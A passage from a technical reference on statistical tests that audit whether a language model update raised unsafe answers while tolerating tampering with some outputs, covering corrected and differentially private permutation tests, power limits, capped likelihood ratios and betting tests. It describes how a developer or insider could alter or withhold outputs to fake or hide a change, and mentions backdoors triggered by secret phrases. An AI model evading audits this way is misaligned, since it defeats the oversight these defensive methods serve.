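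### An alternative built on differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. A randomised procedure meets the standard with privacy parameter ε if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. When ε is small, the published result reveals little about any one person. The same property limits how much a tamperer can change the probability of any result by changing one record.

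Kim and Schrab built a permutation test that meets this standard. It adds random noise to every statistic, including the observed one:

Mᵢ = Tᵢ + (2Δ/ε) ζᵢ, for i = 0, 1, …, B.

Each ζᵢ is an independent draw from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The auditor then computes the p-value from M₀, …, M_B in the usual way. On clean data the noise doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, because every statistic receives noise from the same distribution, so M₀ is still equally likely to have any rank.

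The formula contains a 2 because the test compares two quantities that depend on the data, the observed statistic and the quantile, and the noise has to mask one record's influence on both. A cruder method would protect each of the B + 1 statistics separately, with noise proportional to B + 1, which is about 250 times as much for 500 shuffles.

Schrab and Kim turned this private test into a test that withstands tampering. If one altered record multiplies the probability of a report by at most e^ε, then r altered records multiply it by at most e^(rε). The auditor compensates by running the test at the stricter level α·exp(−rε):

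false-alarm rate with r altered outputs ≤ e^(rε) × false-alarm rate on clean data ≤ e^(rε) × α·e^(−rε) = α.

A small ε adds a lot of noise, but a large ε requires a very strict level. In their analysis of the test's power, Schrab and Kim set ε to the larger of log(e/α)/r and log(e/β)/r, where β is the type II error the auditor will accept. In the running example, with α and β both 5% and r = 20, ε is about 0.2. The auditor then runs the test at a level of about 0.09%. This takes at least 1,087 shuffles, because with fewer, even the smallest possible p-value is above that level. The observed difference must exceed about 0.072 after the noise, compared with 0.062 for the corrected test without noise (this reference's own calculation).

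The noise also makes the verdict partly random, so two auditors with the same outputs and settings can reach different conclusions. The corrected test depends on random shuffles too, but the auditor can make that variation as small as they like by using more shuffles. More shuffles don't remove the noise in M₀. Schrab and Kim therefore recommend the corrected test where reproducibility is critical, as it would be if a developer disputed an auditor's finding. The private test makes more sense if the outputs come from real users' conversations and the auditor has to protect those users when publishing the result.

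### How the tests performed in experiments

Schrab and Kim compared the ordinary, corrected and private tests on two kinds of data, using the MMD with a Gaussian kernel. In each experiment, they drew two samples from the same source, then replaced a growing number of data points in one.

| | Simulated data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each sample | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| One data point | 50 normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 | counts of 3,330 words in a review from the website IMDb |
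| Replacement | 50 numbers with mean 1,000 and the same standard deviation | 3,330 random counts from a geometric distribution |
| Budgets r | 200, 500 and 800 | 100, 200 and 300 |

Every test used 500 shuffles and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers repeated each experiment 200 times and recorded how often each test reported a difference.

With no replacements, all three tests kept false alarms within the 5% limit. As soon as the researchers began replacing data, the ordinary test gave a false alarm every time. The corrected and private tests stayed below 5% for any number of replacements up to r, as the theory guarantees.

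Beyond r replacements, the corrected test and the private test began to report a difference at about the same point. The corrected test then went quickly from almost never reporting one to always reporting one, while the private test's reports became more frequent only gradually. In theory, as the samples grow, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected shrinks at the same rate for both tests, so the corrected test's advantage comes from constant factors that the theory leaves out.

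The tests sometimes began to respond only well above r. The margin assumes that each replacement moves the MMD by the maximum possible amount, and the replacements in these experiments moved it less.

Schrab and Kim count a report of a difference as a success when more than r data points are false, because the test is only required to tolerate up to r. In an audit of two identical versions, the same report would be a false alarm. A report from the corrected test is therefore evidence that either the versions differ or someone altered more than r outputs, and the auditor can't tell which from the test alone.

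The same results also describe a developer who hides a bad update by answering some of the auditor's prompts with the old version. When all 2,000 points in one sample come from a different distribution, the two sources differ. Putting some of the original points back, like using the old version's answers, makes the samples look more alike. The corrected test still detects the difference until enough original points are back to bring the difference below the threshold.

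With 2,000 data points, the test could detect a difference while withstanding the corruption of 800, which Schrab and Kim describe as remarkable, but that difference was about as large as possible. At r = 800 the margin is 1.13, and the MMD with a Gaussian kernel can't exceed 1.41 (this reference's own calculation), so the test can detect a difference only between samples that are almost completely separate.

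The tampering was crude in both experiments. In one, the false numbers lay 10,000 standard deviations from the true ones, so anyone who plotted the data would have noticed them. In the other, each of the 3,330 words appeared an average of 19 times per false review, making a typical false review about 63,000 words long (this reference's own calculation). A careful tamperer would choose replacements that look like ordinary answers. The false-alarm guarantee covers those too, because the proof covers every possible replacement. But the experiments used no language model outputs, and they don't show how the tests respond to subtle tampering beyond the budget or how well they detect the modest differences that a model update usually makes.

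### Later uses

*Iterative Exploration-Driven Sparse SDP Clustering via Thompson Sampling* (Mun, Dubey and Fan, 2025) applies the correction to a problem without a tamperer. Its method sorts data points into two clusters and tests which features have different means in the two. The clusters are estimates, so some points are in the wrong one during the tests. The method treats these misplaced points as corrupted data and adds a margin of 2r/n to the threshold, where n is the size of the smaller cluster. To keep the sensitivity finite, it first passes each value through the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Unlike clipping, this preserves the order of even the most extreme values, though it squeezes them close together.

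An auditor could use the correction in the same way against honest mistakes, such as outputs filed under the wrong version.

No published audit of a language model appears to have used the corrected test. Recent work on auditing models through an API has mostly dealt with a different threat, a provider who secretly serves another model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* ranks one reply from the provider against several from a trusted copy of the model for each prompt. It detected substitutions better than the MMD did with the same number of queries to the provider. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), the provider sends only some of the queries to a cheaper model. The auditor chooses the prompts one at a time and compares each reply with eight from a local copy of the advertised model.

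## How much power does the correction cost, and which changes can no longer be found?

The corrected test adds its margin of 2rΔ to the threshold whether or not anyone has tampered, so a real change has to exceed the margin too. In the running example, the ordinary test finds a rise in unsafe answers from 10% to 13% in about 68% of audits. With a budget of r = 20, the corrected test finds it in about 1%. It finds a rise from 10% to 15%, a 50% increase, in about 17%. The figures for the running example, here and below, are this reference's own calculations.

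### The smallest rise that an auditor can expect to find

Auditors often describe power by the smallest change that a test would find 80% of the time. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, that change is about 2.486 standard deviations. The threshold is at 1.645, and the true difference has to be another 0.842 above it so that chance pulls the observed difference below the threshold in only one audit out of five. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses the same constant to plan permutation tests for a different problem, benchmark questions that have leaked into a model's training data.

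In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.0134, so the approximation gives 2.486 × 0.0134 = 0.033. The exact value is slightly higher, at 0.036, because the number of unsafe answers varies more as they become more common. The corrected test adds 0.040 for the margin, and a further small increase in noise brings the total to 0.078.

A tamperer can also use the 20 changes to hide the rise. If a developer changes 20 of the new version's unsafe answers to safe ones, the observed difference falls by 0.020, and the true rise has to be about 0.10 for the corrected test to detect it 80% of the time.

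| Unsafe rate of the new version that the test finds 80% of the time | Nobody tampers | 20 changes hide the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Corrected test, r = 20 | 17.8% | 19.9% |

If the tampering budget r stays fixed, more data can make up for the power lost to the correction. The ordinary test needs about 800 outputs per version to detect a rise from 10% to 14% with 80% power, while the corrected test needs about 2,400 if r stays at 20.

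### How the smallest detectable difference depends on r and n

Schrab and Kim's Theorem 1 gives the general pattern for the MMD. Let n be the size of the smaller version sample, and suppose the two samples are of comparable size. If the auditor wants a false-alarm rate of α and a type II error of about the same size, then the smallest MMD that the corrected test reliably detects is of order

max( √(log(1/α)/n), r/n ).

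"Of order" means up to a constant factor, which depends on the kernel and which Schrab and Kim don't calculate. The formula therefore describes how the detectable difference grows or shrinks, but an auditor can't use it to choose a sample size.

The proof adds up three quantities:

1. With high probability, the MMD estimated from clean outputs is within about 1/√n of the true MMD.
2. The clean permutation threshold is at most of order √(log(1/α)/n).
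3. The correction and the tampering together cost at most 4rΔ. The margin accounts for 2rΔ, and a tamperer who wants to hide a change can lower the observed statistic by rΔ and raise the quantile by rΔ.

For the MMD, Δ is proportional to 1/n, so the third quantity is proportional to r/n. In the running example, tampering to hide a difference has only about half the effect that the proof allows for, because the threshold for a difference in unsafe rates hardly changes.

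The proof also requires a minimum number of shuffles. By this reference's own calculation, the minimum is about 4,500 when α is 5% and the type II error is 20%. Schrab and Kim's experiments used 500. An auditor who uses fewer than the minimum keeps the false-alarm guarantee, but the theorem no longer guarantees the test's power.

According to the second half of the theorem, no test can improve on this order while maintaining its false-alarm rate despite r alterations. This result applies to kernels that depend only on the difference between two outputs, such as the Gaussian kernel, when the two error rates add up to less than 0.4.

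When r is below about √n, the first term in the formula is the larger one, and it is the same as without tampering. Schrab and Kim conclude that an auditor can have this much robustness "without compromising power" in terms of the rate. This is correct, but the rate ignores constant factors. In the running example, r is 20, which is below √1,000 (about 32), and the correction still increases the smallest rise found 80% of the time from 3.6 to 7.8 percentage points. If the auditor collects 100 times as many outputs and raises r tenfold, in line with √n, both tests find much smaller rises, but the smallest rise the corrected test finds 80% of the time is still about 2.2 times as large as the ordinary test's.

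When r is well above √n, the r/n term dominates. Doubling the budget r then doubles the smallest detectable MMD, and accepting more false alarms barely lowers it.

At r = n, a tamperer could replace every output of the old version with an output of the new one, leaving no information about the old version. Detection can become impossible even at r = n/2, as an example constructed for this reference shows. Suppose the old version never gives unsafe answers, the new one always does, and someone turns half of the new version's answers safe. The auditor sees no unsafe answers from the old version and n/2 from the new one. The data would look the same if neither version ever gave unsafe answers and someone turned half of the new version's answers unsafe. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the versions are identical must therefore miss the real change at least 95% of the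 time. The corrected test reports nothing once r reaches n/2, and a smaller margin could not fix this without raising too many false alarms.

The free allowance of about √n alterations also depends on how the auditor measures the difference. Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, compared a sample with a known distribution over k possible outcomes and measured the difference by total variation distance. If a tamperer controls a fraction γ of the sample, the smallest detectable distance is of order

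k^(1/4)/√n + γ + √(kγ/n) + (kγ²/n)^(1/4).

Only the first term remains when nobody tampers. The others start to matter once γ exceeds the smaller of 1/√n and 1/√k. With 10,000 outputs and a million possible outcomes, tampering begins to reduce power at about 10 altered outputs, rather than the 100 given by √n (this reference's own calculation, leaving out constants). An auditor who sorts answers into very many categories therefore cannot rely on the allowance that holds for the MMD.

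### Why more data stop helping

If r stays fixed as the sample grows, r/n shrinks and the corrected test eventually finds any difference the kernel can detect. But an insider who controls one of the auditor's 50 scoring machines controls 2% of the scores, however many outputs the auditor collects. The budget r then has to grow in proportion to n, so the margin 2r/n stays at 0.04.

| Outputs per version | Smallest rise found, ordinary test | Corrected test, r = 20 | Corrected test, r = 2% of n |
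|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.34 points | 0.38 points | 4.4 points |

The table shows how large a rise from 10% (in percentage points) each test detects 80% of the time on clean data. More data reduces the chance variation, but the figures in the last column can never fall below 4 points.

The required sample size rises steeply as the margin approaches the size of the change. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% with 80% power, the auditor needs about 540 outputs per version if the tampering budget r is zero, 1,500 if r is 1% of n, and 13,500 if r is 2% of n. At 2.4% the auditor needs about 340,000, and at 2.5% no sample is large enough.

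Vallinayagam and colleagues found a similar instability in an easier problem, where the tester knows both candidate distributions exactly. Even with the best possible test, a tiny proportional increase in contamination can greatly multiply the number of observations needed to tell some pairs of distributions apart. If the two distributions are too close for the level of contamination, a tamperer can make both produce the same data, so no number of observations can distinguish them.

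### Changes that look exactly like tampering

No test can avoid this limit by using a better statistic. Suppose the old version's outputs follow P, the new version's follow Q, and the total variation distance between P and Q is ε. Then we can draw pairs of outputs, Y from P and Z from Q, that differ with probability only ε. For example, if the update changed only the unsafe rate, from 10% to 11%, Y and Z can be identical in 99% of pairs, with Y safe and Z unsafe in the remaining 1%.

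We can now compare two audits. In audit A, the versions are identical and both follow P. An insider draws a partner Z for each of the new version's n outputs. If at most r outputs differ from their partners, the insider replaces those outputs; otherwise, the insider changes nothing. In audit B, the update changed P to Q, and nobody tampers.

1. The new version's sample in audit B consists of n independent draws from Q.
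2. The insider's sample in audit A is also n independent draws from Q, except when more than r outputs differ from their partners.
3. The probability of a report in audit B is therefore at most the probability of a report in audit A plus the probability that more than r outputs differ.
4. A report in audit A is a false alarm. A test that withstands r alterations gives one with probability at most α.

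So for every such test,

power ≤ α + P(N > r),

where N is the number of outputs that differ from their partners. It has a binomial distribution with mean εn. When εn is well below r, the last term is almost zero, and the test reports the real change no more often than it is allowed to raise a false alarm. Under Huber contamination, if Q is exactly the mixture (1 − ε)P + εG, the last term disappears altogether, because the insider has no fixed number of changes to stay within.

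The argument doesn't depend on the statistic, the kernel or the shuffling. It also applies to an expert who reads every answer, as long as the expert sees only the same data. Acharya and colleagues used this construction to prove the limits in their own work, and Schrab and Kim adapted it to show that the r/n in Theorem 1 is unavoidable.

If r is 2% of n and the samples are very large, no test can reliably find a rise in the unsafe rate of less than 2 percentage points. If the tamperer may also hide changes, the limit is 4 points. For example, if the old version's unsafe rate is 10%, a test can't distinguish an unchanged new version with 2% of its answers turned unsafe from a new version at 14% with 2% of its answers turned safe, because both show a rate of 12%. The corrected test needs a rise of 4 points on clean data and 6 points against a tamperer who hides the change, so it is within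 a factor of two of the best possible.

An auditor who only compares unsafe rates can recover most of that factor (this reference's own derivation). The r alterations change the pool's total number of unsafe answers by at most r, so the auditor can calculate the exact shuffling threshold for every total within r of the observed one, take the highest and add r/n. If the observed difference exceeds this sum, the difference in the clean data must exceed the clean threshold, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. With 1,000 outputs per version and r = 20, the margin falls from 0.040 to about 0.021, and the smallest rise that the test detects 80% of the time on clean data falls from 7.8 to about 5.8 points.

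### Rare dangerous behaviour

The limit matters most for behaviour that is dangerous even when rare. Suppose an update raises the share of dangerous answers from 0.1% to 0.6% and changes nothing else. With 10,000 outputs per version, the auditor sees about 10 dangerous answers from the old version and 60 from the new one. The ordinary test would detect this rise almost every time. But if the auditor wants protection against tampering with 1% of the new version's outputs, r is 100, and an insider could fake the same result by changing only about 50. No test with that protection can detect the sixfold rise more than about 5% of the time, even with a million outputs.

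At a million queries a day, the rise would add 5,000 dangerous answers daily. Much lower rates can matter too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour may first appear after release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when the model gave its single most predictable answer to each, but 74% produced at least one when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

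An auditor can partly avoid the problem by recording a score based on how likely the model is to show the behaviour on each prompt, instead of a single answer. This helps because the limit depends on the share of records that the update changes, and a behaviour can be rare among answers even when its probability changes on every prompt. Jones and colleagues measure a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. In an example made up for this reference, the update raises this probability from 0.1% to 0.6% on every prompt, and the auditor scores each prompt 1 if its probability is above 0.3% and 0 otherwise. If the measurements are accurate, almost every score goes from 0 to 1. With r at 1% of the prompts, the margin is only 0.02, so the corrected test easily finds the change.

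This doesn't work if the update makes one prompt in 200 reliably dangerous and leaves the rest alone. Then only 0.5% of the scores change, and the limit applies again. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the auditor would have to choose the kinds of prompts likely to be affected.

Measuring small probabilities also takes either many answers per prompt or more access than an ordinary API gives. Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text. This is fast, but the result may differ from the probability that the model would give a useful harmful answer in any wording.

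Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model, made by altering its internal activations. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The small weights could also help against tampering, since one forged answer would count for little. In this reference's own extension of the method, the auditor would cap each weight at 0.05. With 10,000 outputs per version and r = 100, the margin would then be 0.1 percentage points, well below the rise of 0.5 points. However, the method needs the model's parameters, which a regulator with only API access doesn't have.

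The other solution is to secure the data. Audits A and B are indistinguishable only because an insider could have altered the outputs. If the auditor generates and scores 5,000 outputs per version on machines that nobody else can access, r can be zero for those outputs. The ordinary test, run on those outputs alone, then detects the rise from 0.1% to 0.6% more than 99% of the time.

### Robust power without a robust false-alarm rate

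Statisticians also call a test robust if bad data don't stop it from finding real differences. Such a test may offer no protection against false alarms, so an auditor has to check which error a "robust" test controls.

Lambert (1985), in *Robust Two-Sample Permutation Tests*, starts from a specific difference the tester expects to find. Her test makes the p-value as small as possible in the worst case among distributions close to the expected one. The null hypothesis is still that the data are exactly exchangeable. An insider who turns 20 of one version's answers unsafe violates that hypothesis, so the test gives no guarantee against the resulting false alarms.

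*Robustness of One-and Two-Sample Rank Tests Against Gross Errors* (Rieder, 1981) comes closer to what an auditor needs. It widens the null hypothesis from equal distributions to approximately equal ones, which allows for some grossly wrong observations, and derives the highest false-alarm rate and lowest power of rank tests. These tests turn each observation's rank into a score. If the scores can grow without limit, the tests fail completely under the wider hypothesis. Suitably truncating the scores gives a test with the best worst-case performance in large samples. The corrected permutation test needs a statistic with finite sensitivity for a similar reason.

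A well-chosen statistic can preserve power when the same kind of bad data enters both samples. *Robust Multivariate Nonparametric Tests via Projection-Averaging* (Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2018) compares two statistics under Huber contamination, where a fraction ε of the data comes from a contaminating distribution G, with the same ε and G in both samples. The energy statistic compares the average distance between observations from different samples with the average distance within each sample, so a few enormous values can dominate it. The Cramér–von Mises statistic compares the share of each sample that falls below various cut-offs, and gives most weight to the regions where most of the data lie.

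For any fixed contamination rate ε, however small, some distribution G of the contaminating values provably makes the energy test powerless as the samples grow, whereas the power of the Cramér–von Mises test approaches 100% whatever G is. In simulations with 40 observations per sample, 10 coordinates per observation and 5% contamination, the energy test lost much of its power as the contaminating values became more extreme, while the Cramér–von Mises test kept its power. An auditor who compares the lengths of answers could face the same problem if a logging fault occasionally recorded enormous lengths for both versions.

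Neither test needed a margin against false alarms in this setting, because data from identical versions remain exchangeable when both samples are contaminated in the same way. If someone contaminated only one version's sample, the Cramér–von Mises test would eventually report a difference even between identical versions, because the two samples would come from different distributions.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that an adversary can make several widely used two-sample tests miss real differences by making small changes to the data. As a defence, they trained the MMD's kernel on attacked samples so that the test would still find the difference. An auditor who also fears planted differences can combine such a kernel with the corrected test's margin, provided the kernel is bounded and trained on separate data.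 The data must be separate for the same reason that a cap on scores has to be set in advance.

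## Which tests handle tampering without shuffling?

A permutation test uses all the outputs at once, after the auditor has collected them. Some other tests build up evidence one output at a time and limit how much any single output can add. Several of these let the auditor check the result after every output and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) starts with the simplest case, where the tester knows both candidate distributions. Suppose an auditor knows how often the certified version of a model gives each kind of answer (P₀) and how often a particular harmful version would (P₁). The numbers and calculations in this example are this reference's own.

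| Answer | P₀ | P₁ | Likelihood ratio | Capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 80% | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| Rude | 9.9% | 15% | 1.515 | 1.515 |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 4.50 |

An answer's likelihood ratio is its probability under P₁ divided by its probability under P₀. The classical test multiplies the ratios of all the answers and decides for P₁ if the product is large. One dangerous answer multiplies the product by 50, a larger factor than nine rude answers produce together, so anyone who can forge a single answer can swing the result. Huber's remedy is to choose two limits, c′ < c″, and replace every ratio below c′ with c′ and every ratio above c″ with c″.

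The limits depend on the level of Huber contamination, ε. They solve

P₀(ratio < c″) + P₁(ratio ≥ c″)/c″ = 1/(1 − ε),

P₁(ratio > c′) + c′ × P₀(ratio ≤ c′) = 1/(1 − ε).

With ε at 1%, the first equation becomes 0.999 + 0.05/c″ = 1.0101, so c″ is 4.50. The second becomes 0.20 + 0.90c′ = 1.0101, so c′ is 0.900.

To make the certified version look harmful, a tamperer should use the whole 1% for dangerous answers, which changes P₀ to 89.1% harmless, 9.8% rude and 1.1% dangerous. To make the harmful version look certified, a tamperer should use it for harmless answers, which changes P₁ to 80.2% harmless, 14.85% rude and 4.95% dangerous. Statisticians call these two the least favourable distributions, because no other pair within the allowed contamination is harder to tell apart. Their likelihood ratios are 0.802/0.891 = 0.900 for a harmless answer, 1.515 for a rude one and 0.0495/0.0110 = 4.50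 for a dangerous one, which are the capped ratios in the table. Huber proved that the capped test has the best worst-case error rates.

An auditor who sets ε too low can lose this protection entirely. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions for which underestimating ε by a tiny proportion makes the sum of the test's two error rates approach 1 as the sample grows, which is no better than ignoring the data. They also found that, with two known distributions, seeing the data gives a tamperer little advantage. An auditor can offset that advantage by planning for a slightly higher ε and using at most a constant factor more data. In the problem with long lists of numbers that Canonne and colleagues studied, by contrast, seeing the data helped the tamperer enormously.

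### Evidence that the auditor can check at any time

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds. If the null hypothesis is true, a gambler who keeps reinvesting the winnings can't expect to get richer, so a large fortune is evidence against the hypothesis.

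Huber's capped ratios are e-values because their average is at most 1 when the model hasn't changed, even with the allowed tampering. With 1% contamination of P₀, the tamperer raises the average ratio most by forging dangerous answers, which brings it to 0.891 × 0.900 + 0.098 × 1.515 + 0.011 × 4.50 = 1. Without the cap, the average would be 1.49, and the expected product of the ratios would grow by about half with every answer even though the model hadn't changed.

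Let Mₙ be the product of the first n e-values, each with an average of at most 1 given the earlier data. Ville's inequality states that, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(Mₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

The auditor can therefore report a difference as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

1. Stop when the evidence first reaches 1/α, or at output N if it hasn't reached it by then.
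2. Each step multiplies the evidence by something that averages at most 1 given the past, so the evidence at the stopping point also averages at most 1.
3. Let p be the probability that the evidence reached 1/α. Since it is never negative, its average at the stopping point is at least p/α. So p/α ≤ 1, and p ≤ α. This holds for every N, so it also holds without a time limit.

An ordinary test exceeds its stated false-alarm rate if the auditor checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are significant. For example, if an auditor runs a standard two-sided test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate is about 19% (this reference's own calculation).

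### When the hypotheses contain many distributions

Huber's test stops when the product falls below one threshold or rises above another, but he didn't explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen false-alarm rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solved this by turning the test into one that uses Ville's inequality. They divide each capped ratio by

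(its average under P₀) + (c″ − c′)ε.

A change of at most ε in total variation distance can raise the average of a quantity that lies between c′ and c″ by at most (c″ − c′)ε. After the division, the average is therefore at most 1 for every distribution within ε of P₀. In the example with dangerous answers, the divisor is 1.0006, so guarding against the stronger total variation model barely weakens the test. The cap weakens it more. If the answers come from P₁ and nobody tampers, the evidence grows in the long run at a compound rate of about 5% per answer, compared with about 18% for the uncapped test (this reference's own calculation).

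The tamperer can choose each output's distribution after seeing all the earlier outputs. The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as each output's distribution, given the earlier outputs, stays within ε of the null hypothesis.

Real hypotheses, such as "the unsafe rate is at most 10%", are usually composite, meaning they contain many distributions. If the alternative is composite, Saha and Ramdas estimate it from the earlier outputs, using an estimator that a few bad values can't throw off, and use that estimate to judge the next output. If the null hypothesis is composite, they find its member closest to the estimated alternative in Kullback–Leibler divergence and compute the capped ratio against that member. They then divide this ratio by the sum of (c″ − c′)ε and the highest average ratio that any member of the null hypothesis could produce. The result is an e-value for the entire null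 hypothesis.

In the simulations, the null hypothesis was a normal distribution with mean 0, and the alternative was one with mean 1. About 1% of the observations were replaced with draws from a distribution that often produces enormous values. When the null hypothesis was true, evidence from the capped test did not grow, while evidence from uncapped tests fluctuated wildly. On clean data from the alternative, evidence from the capped test grew more slowly than evidence from the uncapped one, but the gap narrowed as ε fell. The curves are averages of only ten runs, so they mainly illustrate the theory and are a weak test of it.

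Saha and Ramdas's test needs a list of the distributions that the null hypothesis allows, whereas a permutation test requires only that the clean outputs are exchangeable when the versions are the same. An auditor who compares two versions rarely knows either distribution. In principle, the auditor could treat each pair of outputs, one from each version, as a single observation and let the null hypothesis contain every distribution of pairs in which both outputs are identically distributed. But for free text, the highest average over such a large set is hard to compute. The test also has no power unless ε is less than half the total variation distance between the hypotheses. In the example, that distance is 10%, so ε must be below 5%.

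### Betting on the difference between two versions

Richter and colleagues avoid the need to know the distributions by betting on differences. In each round, the auditor sends one prompt to both versions and scores both answers between 0 and 1. Let b be the old version's score and b′ the new version's. The evidence is then multiplied by the betting score

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(τ).

The betting function φ is a small neural network. Before each round, the auditor trains it on the earlier rounds to give high values to scores typical of the old version and low values to scores typical of the new one. The network's outputs lie between −q and q for some q below 1/2, so the betting score is always positive. If the versions are the same, b and b′ have the same distribution, so φ(b) − φ(b′) averages zero whatever the network has learned.

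The tolerance τ, which Richter and colleagues write as ε, allows for small changes that the auditor doesn't mind. They measure the distance between the versions by the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the chosen kind could reach. If this distance is at most τ, the betting score averages at most (1 + τ)/exp(τ), which is never more than 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees the false-alarm rate.

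The researchers tested the method on toxicity. They used a public set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and scored the answers with Perspective API, whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. They removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral families, by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints of each model during fine-tuning.

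With τ at zero and up to 2,000 outputs, the test detected even the least altered Llama checkpoints in almost 80% of 48 runs. It needed fewer outputs to detect checkpoints that had changed more. To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models over 24 runs of up to 4,000 outputs.

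A second experiment simulated an auditor who wants to know whether harmless-looking training has made a model more toxic. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, and toxicity rose in all five cases. One version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less. With τ at 0.0038, the estimated effect of changing only the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions every time. It detected a version less often as τ approached that version's estimated distance from the original.

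For some altered models, the estimated distance was still rising when the researchers had used the whole dataset, so the true distance may be larger. If an auditor sets τ from such an estimate, the test may flag changes they meant to tolerate. The test can also miss a change confined to rare prompts, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers.

### How tolerance can absorb tampering

Richter and colleagues designed the tolerance to allow for small real changes, but it can also protect against tampering. The derivation and calculations here are original to this report. Suppose the versions are identical and a tamperer alters the new version's scores. The probability of an alteration in each round is at most δ, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

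1. Without tampering, φ(b) − φ(b′) averages zero.
2. Altering b′ can lower φ(b′) from q to −q at most, so it raises the difference by at most 2q.
3. This happens with probability at most δ, so the average difference is at most 2qδ.
4. If τ = 2qδ, the betting score averages at most (1 + 2qδ)/exp(2qδ) ≤ 1, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below α.

The tamperer may read each score before deciding whether to alter it. If they can alter both versions' scores at rate δ, the tolerance must be 4qδ. An auditor who also wants to allow a real change adds the tolerance for that change.

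In the running example, where scores are 0 or 1, the best network sets φ(0) = q and φ(1) = −q. Before the division by exp(τ), a pair where only the new answer is unsafe multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2q, a pair where only the old answer is unsafe multiplies it by 1 − 2q, and any other pair leaves it unchanged.

The auditor should choose a small q, since every round reduces the evidence by the full tolerance even when the network's bet is small. Suppose the unsafe rate rises from 10% to 13% and δ is 1%. With q at 0.05, the test needs about 3,000 outputs per version on average. With q close to 0.5, the tolerance removes more evidence per round than the rise adds, so the evidence tends to shrink however long the audit lasts. The corrected permutation test with r at 1% of n would need about 12,600 outputs per version to detect the same rise 80% of the time. The permutation test's margin counts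 each alteration twice, but the test also withstands tamperers that the betting test doesn't.

*Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (Inouzhe, 2026) describes another betting test that doesn't require knowing either distribution. It tests whether the total variation distance between two samples' distributions exceeds a chosen share. The test uses part of the data and a kernel to find a function, with values between 0 and 1, that separates the samples well, then bets on that function with the rest of the data. If two versions are identical and tampering has shifted one distribution by at most the chosen share, the test keeps its false-alarm rate. Inouzhe applied it to 45 characteristics of patients who had received a heart catheter and patients who hadn't, and showed with 95% confidence that the distance was above 0.35. The sample size must be fixed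 in advance. The observations must also be independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover a tamperer who reacts to earlier outputs.

### Tests that may abstain

A test could abstain from giving a verdict when the data show signs of tampering. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies this option for two known distributions. A wrong verdict always counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only if nobody has tampered with the data.

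Their rule decides for P₀ if the observed frequencies are close enough to P₀ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, for P₁ if they are close enough to P₁, and abstains otherwise. In a made-up example, the certified unsafe rate is 10%, the feared rate is 20%, and the auditor has 1,000 outputs from the new version. The auditor concludes "unchanged" if 70 to 130 outputs are unsafe and "worse" if 160 to 240 are, and abstains otherwise. On clean data from either distribution, the test fails to reach the correct verdict in about 0.1% of audits. An insider who wants a false verdict of "worse" typically has to change about 60 outputs from safe to unsafe, whereas 45 would be enough if the auditor used a single cut-off at 145.

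Managoli and colleagues considered tamperers who read all the data first and can then replace a share ε of it. In two versions of the problem, chance determines which outputs the tamperer can replace. In the third and hardest, the tamperer chooses them. The same rule makes the error probabilities shrink as fast as possible in all three versions as the sample grows. The rule doesn't use ε, so the auditor can apply it without guessing how much tampering to expect, although the protection weakens as ε rises.

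This theory leaves out a drawback of abstention for auditors. A competitor who only wants to delay a release could be satisfied with an audit that reaches no verdict, and in the example about 31 alterations would typically achieve that. The auditor would also usually abstain if an update really raised the unsafe rate to 14.5% and nobody had touched the data, because 14.5% is not close to either of the two rates.

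### A tampering rate or a fixed number of alterations?

| Test | Tampering it withstands | What has to hold for clean data | When the auditor may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected permutation test | Any r replacements, chosen after seeing all the data | Outputs are exchangeable if the versions are the same | At a sample size fixed in advance |
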